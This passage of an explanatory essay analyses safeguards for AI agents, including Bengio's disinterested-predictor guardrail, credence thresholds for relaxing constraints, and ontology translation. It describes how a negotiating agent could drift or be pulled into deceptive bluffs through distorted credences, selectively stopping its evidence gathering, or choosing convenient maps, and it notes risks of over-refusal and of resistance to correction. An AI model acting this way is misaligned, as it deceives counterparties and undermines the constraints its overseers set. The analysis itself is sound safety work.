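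Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, in which training must treat predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that were equally likely at the outset. For example, suppose a number moves up or down one step at a time, and is more likely to rise when the predictor forecasts a rise. A predictor could steer it to 5 by forecasting a rise whenever it was below 5 and a fall whenever it was above. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't do this, because any pull towards 5 when the number is above zero must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 when it is below. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Strict and permissive readings of a constraint usually aren't mirror images, since one may be simpler than the other, so this symmetry wouldn't by itself keep a predictor neutral between them.

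### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, sort the possible predictors at the start of training into groups that fit the training target about equally well, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. (These figures are invented.)

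They argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

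But drift can produce coordinated mistakes from a single cause. If the predictor's concept of psychological harm has shifted to exclude gradual manipulation, all 10,000 approvals follow from that one error. The relevant probability is then the chance of the shift, which might be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be more common if the mistakes line up this way. They also say that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

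Other objections concern whether the design is useful. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, points out that someone might ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it detected the danger. The post also argues that a system that can't act will learn less than one that can, and that causes can't be inferred from correlations without experiments or prior assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are readily available, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The predictor can also learn from experiments that other people have run, but if nobody has recorded how suppliers react to bluffs, it will have to guess.

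Companies also want agents. Yoshua Bengio told Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he was working on an agent that would choose its actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each was to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. Such an agent would search for actions that score well, so it might find the rare harmful ones that the predictor misjudges, as in the earlier case of one unrecognised deceptive message among 1,000. The 2026 proof does not cover agents built on the predictor, which are left for later work. Cost is another obstacle, because a full-scale model would need billions of dollars and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million. Critics worry that the model will come too late to matter.

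### Whether a disinterested predictor still drifts

Even if the training works perfectly and the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior, its answers could still drift, because the posterior changes as the data grow, and what "deceive" refers to in it can change too. The safety proof doesn't count this drift as a failure, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior represents deception incorrectly, a predictor with the same error can pass as safe.

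Bengio and colleagues argue reasonably that the meaning of ordinary words will stay stable. The predictor uses the same words for a claim that someone makes and for the fact that would make it true. The meaning of "The supplier believes there is a rival offer" therefore has to fit with the sentence's paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with everything the supplier says and does. A strange meaning would explain this evidence less well and take longer to describe, which counts against it. The predictor is also unlikely to stop representing beliefs altogether, as the permissive model does, because it has to estimate whether what people write about beliefs is true.

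The argument is strongest against arbitrary changes of meaning and weaker when a concept splits into several reasonable ones, because each may fit most of the evidence. "Belief", for example, might split into conscious and unconscious kinds. Direct observation won't settle which one is intended, since Bengio and colleagues class people's beliefs and intentions as things the predictor can only infer. They assume that with enough data and computation the predictor won't confidently rule out the intended reading. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and pairs of nearly identical statements.

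If the assumption holds, a split concept makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the predictor gives each of two readings a probability of one half, and a bluff deceives the supplier under only one of them. The predictor should then report a chance of deception of about one half, and a sensible threshold would block the bluff. The guardrail might therefore drift towards refusing too much, which is a drawback but safer than refusing too little. But if the predictor becomes confident in the wrong reading, nothing in the design corrects it.

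The designers also have to say what harm the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues let them do so in ordinary language, but concede that a description with no loopholes for an agent to find would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their proof doesn't need a perfect description. A constraint on a capable negotiating agent comes much closer to needing one.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it can't search selectively by stopping once the evidence favours a particular conclusion, but whoever assembles the data can. For example, a company that profits from bluffs might gather negotiation records until they favour a permissive reading, then start training. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to bring about a particular result, and they don't analyse attacks of this kind.

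### Requiring more evidence before relaxing a constraint

A simpler remedy is to set a higher standard for changes that relax a constraint. Suppose the negotiating agent may adopt the permissive model only when its credence in that model reaches 0.95, instead of 0.5. Its credence starts at 0.2 as before, so the odds in favour of the permissive model start at 0.25 and must now reach 0.95/0.05, or 19.

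If the strict model is true, the average odds can't exceed 0.25, however the agent decides when to stop. The chance of ever reaching the threshold of 19 is therefore at most 0.25/19, or about 1.3%, compared with 25% for the threshold under the old rule. In the earlier example, in which each observation doubled or halved the odds, the agent would need seven more doublings than halvings to reach 19. Of the 800 agents for which the strict model was true, about 6 would wrongly adopt the permissive model, compared with 200 before.

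*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a similar limit for any number of theories. The chance that the true theory's credence ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. Here the strict model's credence would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, a sixteenth of its starting value, so this limit is 6.25%. The calculation with odds gives a tighter limit. The paper also shows how to limit the risk of harm without knowing which theory is true, by using the highest risk estimate from any theory that is still plausible. An agent could likewise refuse to bluff if the bluff were deceptive under any plausible model.

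These limits apply to an agent that updates honestly. If pull distorts the agent's credences, the agent can pass the test without the evidence. The permissive model's best deal is worth 2 more, so a weight of w multiplies the apparent odds by e^(2w). Raising the odds from 0.25 to 19 takes a multiplier of 76, or a w of about 2.17.

| What gets the permissive model adopted | Standard of 0.5 | Standard of 0.95 |
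|---|---|---|
| Selective stopping, if the strict model is true | at most 25% of the time | at most 1.3% of the time |
| Pull alone, with no new evidence | w above 0.69 | w above 2.17 |
| Honest evidence, with each negotiation 1.1 times as likely under the permissive model | 15 negotiations | 46 negotiations |

A strong enough pull therefore still gets through, and less pull is needed when the gap between the deals is larger. If the gap is 20 instead of 2, a w of 0.22 is enough. Pull also combines with selective stopping. With the original gap and a w of 1, the honest odds have to reach only about 2.6, and an agent that chooses when to stop can reach that up to 10% of the time even if the strict model is true. An outside system that calculated the credences itself would remove the distortion, but the agent would still influence which evidence exists.

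Honest drift takes longer, but the rule doesn't prevent it. The 1.3% limit doesn't rule it out either, because it assumes that one of the models is true. For example, the strict model might represent the suppliers' beliefs but get prices slightly wrong, while the permissive model leaves out beliefs but gets prices right. An honest reading of the evidence can then favour the permissive model, even though the suppliers do have beliefs.

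The rule also delays good changes. When the permissive model is right and each observation doubles or halves the odds, an agent needs 21 observations on average to reach the higher standard and 6 to reach the lower one. If each observation takes one negotiation and a permitted bluff is worth 2 more, the agent loses about 30 by waiting.

### When one remedy undermines another

Some remedies for one failure make the other worse. Freezing the world model, the crudest remedy, stops both drift and tampering, but it also blocks honest learning and lets the agent exploit mistakes already in the model.

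Translation has the opposite weakness, because it gives a motivated agent a choice among maps. In De Blanc's corridor, two mirror-image maps fit equally well, but with a cut-off of one half, only one of them forbids the middle cell. Suppose an agent scores each map by its fit plus w times the value of the best deal it permits. If the permissive map fits worse by 0.01 and allows a deal worth 2 more, the agent will select it for any w above 0.005. The same agent needed a w of 0.69 to choose the permissive world model against the evidence.

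Selective search is also more effective with maps than with evidence. If each search from a random starting point is equally likely to find either map of the corridor, an agent that runs ten searches has a 99.9% chance of finding the permissive one at least once. It can then truthfully report that map as one of the two best. An honest reasoner's odds limit how often selective stopping succeeds, but there is no comparable limit on how often repeated searches find a convenient map.

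The choice grows as the maps become more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies the maps researchers use to show that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. It proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm perfectly to any deep network. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random settings, and the maps also worked on new test data. An agent free to use such maps could probably find one under which its bluffs counted as ordinary bargaining, and a good result on test cases wouldn't rule this out.

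Restricting the maps helps. The paper suggests allowing only linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Designers could also forbid anything that at least one well-fitting map forbids, which would settle the corridor's middle cell. But if the maps are unrestricted, that rule might forbid everything.

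Reasons also leave an agent room for choice. An agent that knows deception is wrong because it damages trust can argue that a bluff nobody will discover does no damage. Howe and Carroll's models reinterpreted their principles in much this way. And a rule that requires a credence of 0.95 to relax a constraint but only 0.5 to tighten it will make the constraint stricter over time, even if the evidence is balanced, until the agent is too restricted to be useful.

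These conflicts mostly arise when the agent that benefits from a permissive answer also chooses the map or the reviewer, or decides how to interpret a reason. It therefore makes sense to address pull first, by giving those decisions to people or to a predictor with no stake in them, and then use the more flexible remedies for drift.

| Remedy | Against drift | Against pull | Against selective search | Main cost |
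|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between ontologies | Helps if the new model keeps the relevant distinctions | None, and adds a choice among maps | None, and repeated searches find convenient maps | Needs a cut-off and limits on the maps |
| Asking people about edge cases | Strong, if the agent can still locate them | Weak if the agent chooses whom to ask | Weak unless the first answer is final | People's time, and new checks after each change |
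| Judging in the original ontology | Strong for situations the old model can describe | Blocks gains from switching models | Weak, since the agent can still avoid finding out | A second model, which new situations may defeat |
| Teaching the reasons behind a rule | Promising but untested | Some evidence, but not where training rewards violations | Untested | High-quality data, and room for convenient arguments |
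| Judging future acts by the present model | None | Strong for a large penalty inside the objective | Helps if the penalty is large enough | Resistance to correction |
| A disinterested predictor as judge | Partial, if it keeps the intended reading open | Strong for the predictor, but unproven for agents built on it | Strong only if nobody selects the data for a purpose | Expensive, and may come too late |
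| A credence of 0.95 before relaxing | Delays it | Raises the threshold | Cuts success from 25% to 1.3% if the strict model is true | Slower honest corrections |
| Freezing the model | Complete | Blocks tampering, but not the use of existing gaps | Blocks any change of model | No honest learning |
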